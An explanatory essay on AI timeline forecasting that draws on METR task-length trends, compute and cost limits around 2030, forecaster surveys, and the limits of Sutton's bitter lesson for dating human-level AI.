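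In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes, up from under four minutes for GPT-4. By May 2026 METR had added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It called measurements above 16 hours unreliable in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* because the test set has too few tasks that long. The time horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

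A forecaster who uses this trend needs no estimate of the brain's computing power, but still needs a threshold. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, guesses that AI will seriously speed up its own development once its horizon reaches between a few weeks and a few months. He adds that the corresponding point on METR's chart could be quite different, because METR's tasks don't translate perfectly into real work.

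Starting from 16-hour tasks in March 2026, tasks that take a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) are 3.4 doublings away, and three-month tasks are five doublings away. With a doubling time of four months, systems would reach these lengths in about May and November 2027. With the slower trend since 2019, they would do so in early and late 2028. The four dates are close together, but they all refer to systems that fail half the time, on tasks with clear instructions and a way to score the result. Reaching 99% reliability or handling messier work would take longer, and nobody has measured how much longer.

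People also disagree about whether AI needs time horizons of years. Alexander thinks it doesn't, because companies split most projects into shorter pieces and employees often leave before a project ends. His argument works when someone can describe each piece to the next person, but it's less convincing for research that depends on one person's gradually improving judgement.

METR's chart plots task length against release date, not compute. Compute is still one of the causes of the trend, along with better methods, data and training tasks, so anyone who extends the line assumes that progress in all of these will continue as before.

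The model that the AI Futures Project published in December 2025 again includes compute as an input. In it, compute is used to train AI systems, to run the experiments that lead to better methods, and to run the AI programmers that take over some of the researchers' work. Better methods and more training compute both raise effective compute, which the model converts into time horizons and into progress towards automating all of a company's programming. Once that programming is automated, the speed of further progress depends largely on how well AI systems choose which experiments to run.

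These choices involve judgement. In April 2025, Eli Lifland's median forecast for AI that outperforms top human experts was 2031. By July it was 2033, after corrections to an earlier version of the group's model.

### Forecasts in 2026

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that if the trend in task length holds, AI systems could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. In July 2026, the median dates on the forecasting site Metaculus were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Both are much earlier than the 2039 that Epoch AI's earlier comparison reported for Metaculus forecasters.

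Others expect a much longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 for AGI from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave a median chance of 80%. Toby Ord, quoted in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

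The forecasts differ partly because the institute asked about AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, a harder standard than Metaculus sets for weakly general AI. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But the slower forecasters expect most of the delay to come between doing well on tests and doing well in every occupation, and strong test results don't establish how long that will take.

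### If compute grows more slowly after 2030

Physical compute can't keep growing fivefold a year for long without enough money, chips and electricity. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be possible by 2030. They expected electricity to be the tightest limit, followed by chip manufacturing, particularly packaging and fast memory for AI chips.

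The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's list. Five more doublings would take a single site to about 30 gigawatts, roughly the output of 30 large nuclear reactors. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, but the sites need fast connections between them, and the total demand for electricity stays the same.

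Money could run out at about the same time. If the largest run of 2026 costs $1 billion and the cost keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, the rate that Cottier and colleagues found, the largest run would cost about $300 billion six and a half years later. That is about 1% of American GDP, which is Cotra's limit. Investors might pay that much if AI were already earning enormous sums, so the limit depends partly on how useful the models are by then.

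To see how a slowdown changes the dates, suppose that physical compute grows fivefold a year for four more years and then only 1.6-fold a year, roughly Moravec's rate for prices. Methods improve threefold a year before the slowdown. In the last column, they then improve about 1.4-fold a year, which assumes that their logarithmic growth rate falls in the same proportion as that of compute.

| Growth still needed | No slowdown | Only compute slows | Methods slow as well |
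|---|---|---|---|
| Millionfold | 5.1 years | 5.9 years | 7.8 years |
| Billionfold | 7.7 years | 10.3 years | 16.5 years |

A slowdown in the growth of computing power around 2030 would therefore matter a great deal unless human-level AI is close. It would also make forecasts less certain, because an error in estimating how much computing power human-level AI needs shifts the predicted date by more years when growth is slow.

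Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model, in which better methods depend entirely on compute for experiments, corresponds to the last column. In their forecast, which uses OpenAI's projection of its own future compute, AI systems reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend implies. But if automated researchers can find better methods with the chips they already have, as the AI Futures Project's model allows, progress in methods could make up for slower growth in compute, or more than make up for it.

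This disagreement also affects how to interpret recent progress. Chips, spending and methods all improved quickly between 2020 and 2026, so the data can't show what better methods would have achieved with a fixed supply of compute. A real slowdown in compute growth would be the first good test of that.

### What the bitter lesson leaves out

Using Sutton's essay to forecast the date of human-level AI from compute alone requires several assumptions. The first is how much compute some general method would need to reach human level. Neither the essay nor the scaling laws give this amount.

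For the date to be right, a suitable method must also exist by the time the compute does. Researchers can use the bitter lesson to decide what kind of method to look for, but it doesn't limit how long the search could take. Sutton thinks that fundamentally new ideas are still missing, so his view offers little support for a date calculated from transformers.

The bitter lesson also leaves open how fast methods will improve, which is the number Cotra got wrong. It implies that the best improvements will make good use of more compute, but it is consistent with improvement of either 30% or 200% a year. In the example of a 10¹¹-fold gap, that difference alone accounted for nearly eight years.

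A forecast based only on computing power also assumes that data, practice tasks and ways of scoring them will keep up. Sutton would like agents to get all of these from experience, so that the shortage of human text would no longer matter. But real-world experience takes time, and faster chips don't shorten a clinical trial or a growing season.

Finally, compute has to keep growing until it reaches the threshold. Sutton's argument starts from the premise that the cost of computation has fallen and will probably keep falling. Because the argument depends on that premise, it can't be evidence that power stations, chip factories and investors will provide another millionfold increase in compute.
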